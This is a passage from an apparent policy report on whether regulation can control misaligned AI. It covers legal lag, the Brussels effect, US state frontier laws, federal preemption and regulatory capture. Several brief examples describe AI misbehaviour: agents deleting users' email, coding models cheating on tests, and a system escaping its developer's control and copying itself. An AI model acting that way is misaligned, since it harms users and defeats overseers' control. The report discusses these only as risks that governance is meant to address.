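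A regulator also can't hold a power in reserve unless a legislature has granted it. The European Commission can now wait and see in Rinehart's sense, because it has the authority to restrict a model and can choose when to use it. A government without that authority would first have to pass a law, which took the EU three years. Rinehart mainly criticizes hurried state legislation and says speculative risks belong at the federal level, so his argument allows for a reserve power of this kind.

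A compromise would be to leave researchers alone and regulate a technology only as it approaches the market. Andrew Askland considers this in his introduction to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). He thinks it would be imprudent, because officials learn more easily if they follow a technology from early on, and because by then the design may depend on too many other things to be changed. A further objection in the case of misalignment is that a model can do damage from inside its developer's systems before anyone offers it for sale.

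### Laws that outlast their reasons

A more serious worry about early regulation is that its mistakes last. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that new technologies provoke wonder, then fear, then legislation, and that lawmakers acting out of fear usually know too little to write good rules. The Catholic Church, for example, first welcomed the printing press as a "divine art" and later came to fear it. Dickinson concludes that lawmakers should respond to new technology rarely and modestly, and that any changes they make should be general.

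Dickinson and Frazier explain why a bad statute tends to survive. Companies reorganise around it, and the people who make a living from compliance come to support keeping it. A bad statute can also spread. California's flammability rule for furniture effectively became a national standard before people understood the health harms of the flame-retardant chemicals that manufacturers used to meet it.

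The best example comes from Marchant, who generally wants law to move faster. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Scientists then thought carcinogens were rare, but they soon found that perhaps half of all chemicals cause cancer in animals at very high doses, and that most natural foods contain traces of some carcinogen. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts held them to the words of the statute, and Congress didn't update it until 1996. For most of those 38 years the law lagged behind the science by being too strict. Marchant also thought in 2011 that it was too early to regulate nanotechnology, because its risks and even its definition were so uncertain.

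Collingridge's dilemma applies to law. A statute is easiest to change before anyone knows its effects, and by the time they are clear, it is entrenched. Law on misalignment is particularly vulnerable to this problem because the science is young. For example, a duty to monitor a model's reasoning could easily remain in force after it has stopped being useful.

The usual reply, that a bad law is reversible and a catastrophe is not, is true but supports only laws that would reduce the chance of a catastrophe. A hasty law might not, and might even increase it by diverting a developer's safety staff into useless paperwork. A better reply is to apply Collingridge's advice to the statute itself and make it easy to correct, by putting the goal in the law and the technical details somewhere that officials can change them, or by giving the law an expiry date. Dickinson and Frazier accept this in part.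 They would rely mainly on court-made law but allow narrow, temporary statutes where new and systemic risks appear, though they doubt that legislators have the patience to write them well.

### Law that applies from the first day

AI has always been subject to some law. Rinehart counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on it, and also cites consumer protection law and the power to recall products. Dickinson and Frazier add negligence, product liability and defamation. A court doesn't need a new statute to ask whether a company designed its system carefully or gave adequate warnings. If a system is too complicated for the victim to show exactly what went wrong, existing doctrines can let the court infer negligence from the accident or hold the manufacturer liable without proof of fault. Lawsuits also bring out facts about failures that no legislator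 could have anticipated, and a judge can decide one case without writing rules for every future model.

This is a good answer to the claim that AI operates in a legal vacuum. The second premise has to be the narrower claim that no early rule *fits*. Fraud law applies to a developer that lies about its safety tests, but not to one that sincerely believes misleading results. Consumer protection law suits the case of the customer whose inbox was deleted better than that of a model that misbehaves inside the company that built it.

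Negligence law has a similar gap. A developer that took every precaution known at the time might owe nothing, even if its model caused a disaster. Strict liability would close that gap, but compensation can't repair an irreversible harm, and a company can't pay more in damages than it owns. The prospect of liability still gives developers a reason, perhaps a strong one, to be careful beforehand. But this report counts court liability separately from regulation, so if regulation works only because lawsuits cover the years before it arrives, regulation alone does not control misalignment.

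Legislators can also try to write rules that fit future technologies. The US Copyright Act of 1976 protects works in any medium "now known or later developed", and it has outlasted several generations of media, but Dickinson and Frazier point out that courts are struggling to apply it to works that people make with AI. Technology-neutral language can still contain assumptions from its own time. In its 2021 proposal, the EU assumed that each AI system would have a particular purpose, and this caused trouble within two years.

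For misalignment, the most durable rule would probably be a general one, such as a ban on releasing a frontier model without a convincing case that it is safe. Such a rule doesn't mention compute or any method of training or testing, so it would not need rewriting when those changed. But someone would still have to decide what counts as "convincing", which is no clearer than "bias", the word that delayed New York City's audit rule for hiring software. A general rule therefore moves some of the delay from the legislature to the regulator. This is usually an improvement, since a regulator can revise guidance more easily than a legislature can amend a statute.

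### When catching up is good enough

Regulation often starts late and still succeeds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article on how societies have managed environmental and safety risks, describes a typical case in which people put millions of dirty cars on the road before cleaning them up. Supporters of pollution controls often lost the first political fight or two. Control eventually caught up because the harm became harder to dispute as the number of cars grew, and the cost became easier to accept as engineers improved the equipment. The article counts this as a success only if nature can tolerate the delay without a sudden or irreversible collapse.

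Much everyday misalignment resembles the dirty cars. An agent that deletes email, or a coding model that cheats on its tests, does more harm as more people use it, but the victims notice and complain, and a late rule can still prevent most of the total damage. A system that escaped its developer's control and copied itself widely would be different, because a rule made afterwards could do little to contain it. The experts in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* disagree about how much of the danger is of this second kind.

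The same article classes artificial intelligence as a weakly defined technology, where one name covers many activities with different risks, and controls aimed at the name can easily cover too much or too little. A single verdict on whether AI regulation is too slow would be a similar mistake. An 18-month wait for a rule about office agents is probably tolerable, but the same wait for the power to stop a dangerous model might not be. The SAFE AI Act makes this distinction by exempting its emergency powers from the wait.

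## Rules divided between countries and between US states

An American regulator with emergency powers could halt a dangerous model in the United States, but not one in China. The argument's third premise is that this division of authority leaves misaligned systems out of regulators' reach. Whether it does depends largely on which rule companies follow when governments disagree. A single government can raise standards everywhere if companies end up following the strictest rule, but if they can choose the most lenient, one indifferent government can undo much of the others' work.

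### Complying, evading and leaving

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation* (2025), model the problem as a game between governments and companies. The simplest version has one government, which thinks only about its own territory:

1. The government decides whether to regulate.
2. If it does, companies either comply or evade the rule by moving the regulated activity abroad while still selling to customers at home.
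3. If companies evade, the government either tolerates it or escalates, often by extending its law to what companies do abroad.
4. Companies decide whether to stay in the market or leave.

Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to a more lenient jurisdiction. It is easier with digital products than with physical ones because digital products arrive over the internet, not through a port where customs officers can seize them. Google scanned the books for Google Books in the United States, where it could rely on the "fair use" exception in copyright law. Europeans could use the service even though the copying might have broken European law if Google had done it in Europe.

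Governments can also escalate effectively. After a US appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give emails stored in Europe to the FBI, Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018. American companies served with a warrant must now hand over data wherever they store it.

For a single country, the game can end in four ways. The government may leave the technology unregulated because it thinks the harm is small or enforcement would cost too much. Companies may all comply with the rules. Some may comply while others evade the rules and the government fails to stop them. Finally, companies may withdraw, as Google and Meta did from China. Lancieri and his co-authors think evasion is relatively rare, partly because companies expect governments to respond to it.

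The EU AI Act covers companies based abroad, in effect extending its reach before companies could relocate to avoid it, but some gaps remain. The Act requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unclear whether that law covers training outside the EU, so developers have a reason to train elsewhere.

A company could also avoid duties without moving anything. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes how a company might arrange its business to fall outside the EU AI Act's scope, qualify for an exemption, or fall into a category with lighter duties. Companies could also exploit differences in how national authorities apply the Act. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) examines the schemes in which companies try out systems under official supervision, and predicts that companies will shop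 around among countries for the most convenient one. These warnings about what companies could do don't establish how often they do it.

### Four global outcomes

When several governments regulate AI, companies can reward a lenient country with jobs and tax revenue, which gives it a reason to stay lenient while other countries bear the harm. Lancieri and his co-authors cite Ireland's treatment of technology companies as an example. Governments also compete for leadership in AI. The outcome depends mainly on how much governments disagree and how much companies save by selling one product everywhere.

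| Global outcome | When it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Several local regimes | Governments differ, but adapting a product is cheap | Consumer protection |
| Harmonisation | Different rules are costly, and governments can agree on common ones | Antitrust review of mergers |
| Brussels effect | Separate versions are costly, one large market is strict, and other governments don't insist on laxer rules | USB-C sockets on iPhones |
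| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Rules on online content |

In their article, Lancieri and colleagues expect AI rules to fragment, with occasional cooperation, probably within blocs of friendly countries. They call this "strategic fragmentation" in a summary for the website ProMarket. Governments would keep control in the areas where they care most about independence, such as computing infrastructure and training data, and cooperate where common rules bring clear economic benefits. Lancieri and colleagues doubt that a Brussels effect or global harmonisation will emerge, because governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security.

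The model organises possibilities without estimating how likely each one is. Its reading of a particular country's direction can also be wrong. The summary cites a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation as a sign that the United States was turning towards industry's preferences, but the Senate later removed the ban almost unanimously. The stated condition for changing the forecast is a growing international consensus that AI threatens humanity enough to justify safeguards like those on nuclear weapons.

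### When a strict rule spreads

The Brussels effect, in which companies follow EU rules worldwide, is the main reason to think that divided authority might not matter much. For example, after the EU required USB-C, Apple switched iPhones to it everywhere, although it could have kept its own charging port on those sold outside Europe.

A company facing a strict rule in one market can compare three costs. Let $K$ be the cost of complying in that market, $S$ the cost of applying the strict version everywhere else, including lost sales, and $F$ the cost of making and maintaining a separate version. Let $M$ be the profit the company would give up by leaving the strict market. It will adopt the strict version worldwide when

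$$S < F \quad \text{and} \quad K + S < M$$

Suppose the EU required AI agents to ask for confirmation before every purchase. A separate European version might need little more than a changed setting and cost a company \$2 million, while adding the confirmation step worldwide might irritate customers elsewhere and cost it \$50 million. The company would make two versions, and the rule would protect only Europeans.

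Suppose the EU required developers to change how they train a model. A second training run might cost \$500 million, and using the stricter method everywhere might cost \$100 million in performance and delay. If compliance in Europe costs \$20 million and the European market is worth \$1 billion, the company will train one strict model for the world. If the European market is worth only \$80 million, the company will leave Europe. This invented example shows why a rule is more likely to spread if it concerns something expensive to duplicate.

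The Brussels effect should therefore be stronger for duties on training than for duties on deployment, but much depends on how the law defines the training duty. If it covers only training within the EU, a developer can train elsewhere, as Google did with its scanning. If it bans the sale of models in the EU unless they were trained in a certain way, the duty applies wherever the training happens, though the regulator would still need records of training done abroad.

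"One model, trained once" is also a simplification, because developers often adjust a finished model with further training, which costs much less than starting again. A rule about how a model behaves might therefore lead developers to release a cautious European variant of the same underlying model. A rule about the main training run would be harder to confine to one market.

Disclosure duties spread almost automatically, since a safety plan that a company publishes for Californians is available to everyone else.

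Developers can also delay a release. Lancieri and his co-authors report that Apple and Meta held back AI models from Europe and blamed its unpredictable regulation. This is a problem for rules on misalignment, because a developer's most capable model may be one it uses only internally, in a country without such rules. The EU cannot use access to its market as leverage over a model that nobody offers there.

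Another government may also object. No country cared much about Apple's old charging socket, but American officials care a great deal about AI. If one government forbids what another requires, no single version of an AI system can satisfy both.

### Harm that crosses borders

Weak rules in one country do limited damage if the harm stays within its borders. Weak rules on faulty toasters, for example, lead to more kitchen fires in that country but not in its neighbours. A misaligned agent with internet access could attack computers anywhere, including in countries with strict rules.

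Suppose ten countries host frontier developers, and let $p_i$ be the chance in a given year that a model in country $i$ causes a failure that spreads worldwide. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one such failure is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{10}(1-p_i)$$

If each of ten countries has a 5% risk, the risk for the world is about 40%. If nine of them cut their risk to 0.1% and the tenth does nothing, the world's risk falls to just under 6%. Citizens of the nine would still face almost 60 times the risk their own country creates, and the nine could not bring the total below 5% by tightening their rules further. If the tenth country also cut its risk to 0.1%, the total would fall to about 1%.

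This calculation leaves out arbitrage. If developers move to the tenth country to avoid the strict rules in the other nine, its risk will rise, and some of the improvement will disappear. The lenient country has little reason to object, since it gets the jobs and tax revenue and bears only part of the harm.

An agreement would probably need fewer than ten governments. A small number of companies do most frontier development, and they need chips, electricity and skilled staff, which a small country with lax rules may not have. The governments that matter most for now are those of the United States and China. An agreement is easier when fewer governments have to sign it, but the rivalry between these two makes it harder.

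Talks between the US and China have so far fallen well short of common rules. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected them to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

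Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump said the United States opposed "globalist" regulation, as Veja reports in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Officials still had to settle the details of the incident channel. Both sides promised more cooperation but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

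An incident channel could be valuable if a misaligned agent crossed from one country to the other, since each government might otherwise mistake it for an attack. But neither government has accepted a duty that the other can inspect or enforce, so the dialogue is not regulation. It fits the forecast of fragmentation with bursts of cooperation fairly well.

### Frontier laws in the states

Rules also differ between US states. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. Curl and Rozenshtein complain that the media call all of these "AI legislation", though some concern faked videos, some biased decisions and some rogue AI systems. Only a few laws deal with frontier developers.

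California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, both mainly require developers to publish their safety plans and report what goes wrong. Utah's HB 286, a bill that failed in 2026, took the same approach.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Utah HB 286 (failed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above $10^{26}$ training operations | Above $10^{26}$ training operations | Above $10^{26}$ training operations |
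| Annual revenue for the heaviest duties | Above \$500 million | Above \$500 million | At least \$500 million |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Publish, with a child protection plan for some chatbots |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 15 days |

California can fine a large developer up to \$1 million per violation, and New York up to \$1 million for a first violation and \$3 million for later ones. For a company with \$500 million in annual revenue, \$3 million is 0.6% of revenue, compared with the EU's maximum fine of 3%.

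Illinois's SB 315 is another frontier safety law. In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal bill called the Great American AI Act. Hendrix notes in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the law firm DLA Piper thought the bill's frontier provisions drew on the laws in all three states.

Besides requiring publication, the draft would have made large developers hire licensed independent auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The maximum penalty was \$1 million per violation per day.

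The state laws conflict less than their number suggests, because companies can satisfy all of them on incident reporting and safety plans by following the strictest rule, much as they do under the Brussels effect. A developer that reports every serious incident within 24 hours would meet the deadlines in both California and New York, and it can write one safety plan detailed enough for both states. Moving its headquarters would do little to free it from these laws if it still wanted customers there.

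### Federal attempts to displace state law

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. A federal *ceiling* stops states from passing stricter rules than Congress has, while a federal *floor* sets a minimum and leaves stricter state laws in place. The difference matters for misalignment because a weak ceiling could leave the country with less regulation than it had before.

On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, quickly ending the most sweeping attempt at preemption. In December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money and called for Congress to create a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Lennett's *Trump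 and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (2026).

An executive order is not a statute, and Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the president has no authority to abolish state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia also objected to federal preemption.

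But the federal government can influence a state legislature without winning in court. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, an AI bill, and considered it "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast recounts in *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's author, Doug Fiefia, was a Republican, as was the administration, so the dispute was not simply between parties. Fiefia later unseated a state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

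Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued Colorado over its 2024 AI Act. Before any court had ruled, the state replaced the Act with a law based on giving people notice and dropped many of the Act's safety and testing requirements. It is hard to know how much the lawsuits contributed to the change.

Congress moved towards a narrower form of preemption. The June draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, a long time at the rate of progress METR has measured. States could still have regulated how people used the models. Trahan's office said the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general would help enforce the federal standards. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, replied that the draft would turn the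 existing minimum standards into a maximum, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which covers only developers that train models above $10^{26}$ operations. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Many proposals don't cover internal use.

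Section 9(b) of the bill would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which were the core of HB 286. States would keep their general laws, protections for children and rules for people who deploy or use AI.

On 19 November, after the Democrats' election victory, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", meaning the federal standard would replace only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues add that the new version would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

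Under a federal floor, someone has to decide whether a state law is stricter than the federal one, and the answer won't always be obvious. Suppose federal law required developers to report ten kinds of incident within 15 days, and a state required them to report five of those kinds within 24 hours. The state law would set a shorter deadline but cover fewer incidents. A court could keep the shorter deadline for those five and apply the federal rule to the rest, but until it did, companies would not know exactly what the law required.

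The redraft is also still a proposal. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that, at a debate on 1 December, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Butler did not expect one. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, expected some progress but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

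### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption make a reasonable point about cost. A company that operates in every state has to find out what each law requires and sometimes change its product to comply. Schruers cites online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can collect or keep to do it, a conflict that companies can't resolve by being more cautious. He also worries that states will define AI products differently, and that small businesses will withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult.

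In November 2025, Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the tech trade group CCIA, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about \$600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About \$561 billion of this is additional tax revenue, which he attributes to faster adoption of AI. The estimate uses CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

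Almost 94% of the estimate therefore depends on preemption speeding up adoption, faster adoption making the economy more productive, and higher productivity raising tax revenue. If the effect on tax revenue were a third as large, the total would be about \$226 billion. If there were no effect, it would be about \$39 billion. The estimate also measures savings to the federal budget, not benefits to society. A state law that prevented an accident would benefit the people it protected even if the Treasury collected less tax.

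CCIA's case concerns state AI law in general. CCIA counted 1,134 state bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, slightly fewer than Curl and Rozenshtein found. Most of the cost of having so many laws comes from those that don't cover frontier safety. The few that do are more relevant to misalignment, and they put their heaviest duties on companies with at least \$500 million in revenue, so the worry about small businesses mostly doesn't apply to them. Federal law could preempt conflicting state laws on, say, hiring software and leave the frontier laws in place.

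A stronger argument for national rules is that misalignment is a national problem. A dangerous model trained in Texas could harm people in New York, whose legislature has little control over what happens in Texas. The National Governors Association, which represents governors of both parties, wants the federal government to oversee national and international risks while states govern uses of AI in fields they already supervise, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* (2026). Fiefia opposes broad preemption but also thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

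Some of the disagreement is therefore about whether effective federal regulation should be in place before state laws are displaced. If Congress passed a demanding federal law with a well-staffed regulator, state frontier laws would matter less. If it displaced state laws first and then failed to enforce its own, nobody would be regulating frontier development. A federal minimum that states could exceed would avoid relying on the federal law to work, but would involve some duplication.

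### Learning from several regulators

Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", which can test different approaches and provide examples for Congress. The federal draft is some evidence of this, since it appears to draw on three state laws. Experience in the states could also show whether New York's 72-hour deadline brings in better reports than California's 15 days, or just many hasty and useless ones. Congress and other governments could then decide whether to adopt the shorter deadline without having to guess.

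States that try different rules can learn which reports are informative and which duties cost too much, but their experiments are less useful for showing whether a rule prevents misalignment. Developers generally sell the same model in every state, so lawmakers can't compare accidents under California's rule with accidents under New York's. Serious failures are also rare, so lawmakers would learn very little from several years without one.

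The state laws closely resemble each other. When states copy each other's rules, companies save money, but the states test fewer approaches. If $10^{26}$ operations proved to be a poor threshold, every law that uses it would have the same flaw.

The other argument for several regulators is that they are harder to capture, meaning to make them serve the industry instead of the public. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central AI regulator would be a single target for lobbying. Its main concern is that professions threatened by AI would use the regulator to hold the technology back, but AI companies could also lobby it to weaken safety rules. The paper favours private governance, though, so it objects to central government regulation without endorsing fifty state regulators.

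Whether numbers protect regulators depends again on which rule governs. Suppose an industry has a 30% chance of capturing any one of five regulators, and that each attempt is independent. If companies have to follow the strictest rule, they need to capture all five, and the chance of that is

$$0.3^5 \approx 0.24\%$$

If they can choose the most lenient rule, they need to capture only one, and the chance is

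$$1-0.7^5 \approx 83\%$$

US states are closer to the first case as long as stricter state laws stand and companies want to do business in every large state. Countries competing to host AI developers are closer to the second. Europe's privacy law has had a similar problem. The regulator in the country where a company has its European base usually leads enforcement, and Lancieri and his co-authors claim that technology companies prevented enforcement by capturing Ireland's regulator.

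The independence assumption is too favorable to the states, because the same trade groups lobby many legislatures with the same arguments, and a legislature that copies another's law may copy its concessions too. But lobbying in every state takes effort, and the industry doesn't always win. CCIA opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI law, at a hearing in March 2026 and in May asked the governor to veto it, but he signed it. In Utah, the White House supported the opponents of regulation.

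## What regulatory capture is and how it is shown

CCIA openly lobbied Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, as its members wanted, and lost. If the governor had vetoed the bill, some people would have called it regulatory capture and others ordinary politics. The argument's fourth premise, that the companies under the rules help to shape them, is true either way. But it supports the conclusion only if the companies' influence makes the rules worse at controlling misaligned systems.

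### Stigler's claim and a stricter test

The economist George Stigler gave the theory of capture its best-known form in 1971. Dickinson quotes his claim that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Stigler thought companies often had good reason to want rules, because a rule can keep competitors out.

Mancur Olson had already explained, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), how a small industry can beat a public that vastly outnumbers it. Suppose a safety rule would be worth \$1 billion to Americans and would cost five companies \$100 million each. The public would gain twice what the companies lost. But each of 340 million people would gain about \$3, which is hardly worth an evening spent reading the draft, while each company could sensibly spend millions on fighting it. In general, if a benefit $B$ is spread evenly over $n$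 people, and one person's effort raises the chance of winning by $q$, a self-interested person will make the effort only if it costs less than

$$q\frac{B}{n}$$

For an ordinary citizen, both $q$ and $B/n$ are tiny. For one of five companies, neither is.

Olson's theory fits misalignment only in part. A catastrophe would harm each person far more than losing \$3 would, which raises $B/n$, but $q$ stays tiny, so people are still tempted to leave the work to others. But people also vote and join campaigns for reasons besides personal gain, and November's exit poll suggests that politicians can now win votes on AI. The theory is probably a better guide to obscure decisions, such as the wording of a testing standard, than to ones that make the news.

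Neither theory explains how an outsider can recognise a captured regulator. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) takes one definition from earlier work, under which an agency is captured if it consistently adopts the policies that regulated companies favour. By this definition, an agency counts as captured even if it agrees with the companies because they are right.

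In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test, which requires anyone alleging capture to show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended this shift and acted to bring it about. Showing that policy moved away from the public interest requires an account of that interest that other people can challenge. They also distinguish between weak capture, which reduces the good that regulation does, and strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no regulation would. Weak capture would be enough for the argument here, which concludes only that regulation alone is unreliable.

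The test is hard to meet, as Dickinson's main example shows. In 2018 a property developer funded a ballot initiative on privacy in California. Legislators rushed through their own bill, the California Consumer Privacy Act, to head off the initiative, and industry lobbyists helped soften the bill with vague definitions and exceptions. That is good evidence of action and intent. On the public interest, Dickinson claims only that the bill circumvented what voters wanted, and he says in a footnote that he is not claiming their preferences would have made good policy. He also thinks that this could have happened without anyone acting in bad faith, and that the law meaningfully expanded people's rights. His example therefore shows that companies got a law they preferred, but it doesn't prove that the public lost out.

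### Money, information, outlook and jobs

Money is the most familiar route to capture, whether through bribes, legal donations or threats to take investment elsewhere. Payments are easier to find than other kinds of influence because they leave records, but a donation to a politician who already agreed with the donor does not show that the money changed any policy.

In 2010, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described a less obvious route to regulatory capture, which she called information capture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) explains it as companies gaining control over decisions through the volume and complexity of the technical material they submit. None of the material has to be false. For example, an official with a month to read 40,000 pages needs a summary, and the company that wrote the pages is well placed to provide one.

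A frontier developer could gain similar control by giving the regulator too little information, because the developer may be the only source of what the regulator needs to know. Dickinson points out that expertise doesn't entirely solve this, since even a regulator with good engineers would not know how a particular company adjusts its systems while they are in use or which trade-offs it makes.

Officials can also come to share the industry's outlook. They spend their working lives with its people, learn its vocabulary, and start to see its problems as their own. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* describes this as an almost sociological process that need not involve corruption. The press may contribute. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of the *New York Times*'s AI coverage in which 67% of the quotations came from technology companies and 6%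 from civil society groups. Capture through a shared outlook is the hardest kind to prove, because the official sincerely believes in the policy and the company may never have tried to persuade anyone.

Finally, people move between industry and government. Cédric O, France's former secretary of state for digital affairs, became an adviser to and shareholder in Mistral, a French AI developer. An official who hopes for such a job has a reason to go easy on a future employer. Hiring from industry into government creates conflicts too, but it also brings knowledge that governments need. Dickinson cites a US government audit office that found "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise". A ban on hiring from AI companies would remove some conflicts of interest but leave the regulator more dependent on the information those companies chose to submit.

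### A regulator that relies on a laboratory's tests

Suppose a frontier developer tests a new model for misaligned behaviour, finds none and sends the results to a regulator. Four people at the regulator can understand the results. They find nothing wrong with them and approve the model. Real arrangements are only a little more complicated. Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) note in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* that the EU AI Act in many cases leaves companies to assess the risks of their own systems.

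The regulator is not captured under Carpenter and Moss's test merely because it relies on the developer. The developer knows the model best, and ignoring its results would be foolish. The case changes if the developer lobbies to make its tests the legal standard knowing that they miss something, or if it persuades the regulator to drop an independent check. Dickinson describes a milder form of capture, in which dominant companies present their internal practices as "best practices" that rivals struggle to follow.

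An outsider could learn something about capture by checking whether the regulator sees the raw test results, chooses some of the tests and can rerun them. The regulator's record of decisions is harder to interpret, because a regulator that has approved 50 models in a row may be captured or may have seen only acceptable models. Cases in which an independent tester found a fault that the developer had missed or not reported are more informative, because they show how the regulator responds to evidence of a problem.

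It also matters how much power a company's internal testers have. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at technology companies. These employees had little authority over products. They mainly won changes by presenting them as improvements in quality or as a response to regulation, and concerns that fitted neither description were much harder to advance. The study is small and now fairly old, and safety testers at a frontier developer may have more power than ethics staff did. But if they don't, a regulator that trusts a company's internal checks is also trusting the outcome of arguments between the company's employees. Legal requirements can help the more cautious employees win those arguments, so a regulator can influence the tests without doing any itself.

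A misaligned model does the same harm whether the regulator was captured or honestly mistaken. The fourth premise can therefore support the argument without proof of capture, provided that regulators depend on developers for the facts. Proof matters more in choosing a remedy. A dependent regulator needs its own testers and access to the models. A captured regulator might get both and not use them, so it would also need rules on lobbying and conflicts of interest.

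### What studies of AI policy have measured

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), an early study by Kevin Wei and three co-authors, used interviews with policy experts. According to a summary by Birhane and colleagues, the channels of influence it identified included setting the agenda, shaping academic research, managing information, influencing the media, and what Wei and his co-authors call "cultural capture through status". Interviews can reveal private dealings that leave no public record, but they are weaker evidence of how often capture happens, since experts can report only what they have seen or suspect.

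Birhane and colleagues built a much longer list from earlier research and from news reports that seven experts discussed over ten months. It has 27 mechanisms in five categories:

| Category | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, private meetings |
| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Officials taking industry jobs or owning shares in regulated companies |
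| Market influence | 4 | Setting standards through an industry consortium |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Disregarding existing laws, retaliating against whistleblowers |
| Influence on knowledge and debate | 10 | Funding research, exaggerating what a technology can do |

They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. All but 11 of the articles contained at least one.

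The totals depend heavily on how the researchers chose the articles, so they do not show that companies have captured 89% of AI policy. The researchers took 25 of the articles from a collection they had assembled on regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports about AI regulation, published around three international AI summits between October 2023 and March 2025. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%.

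They also depend on judgement. Two people labelled each article separately, and chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. They agreed on at least one mechanism for another 44, and on none for the remaining 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any labels they could not agree on. This is a reasonable method, but the low initial agreement suggests that another pair of readers could have produced a rather different list.

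Several of the mechanisms are not capture in the sense used here. A company that ignores copyright law has broken a rule without turning that rule to its own advantage, and a company that exaggerates its product may just be trying to sell it. The list works better as a guide to where investigators might look for capture. Birhane and colleagues say that their study "does not seek to quantify the extent to which capture occurs", and that it cannot link any mechanism to a change in regulation. They still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, and they may be right, but counting instances in the news can't establish that.

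Tran and colleagues studied the narrower question of who gives evidence to American regulators. Before making a rule, a federal agency normally publishes a proposal and has to consider public comments on it. The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI from ten agencies. After removing duplicates and anything shorter than two pages, they had 2,664 left, of which 709 came from businesses. They used a language model to find the sources that each comment cited. In a sample they checked, about four in five of the extracted citations were correct.

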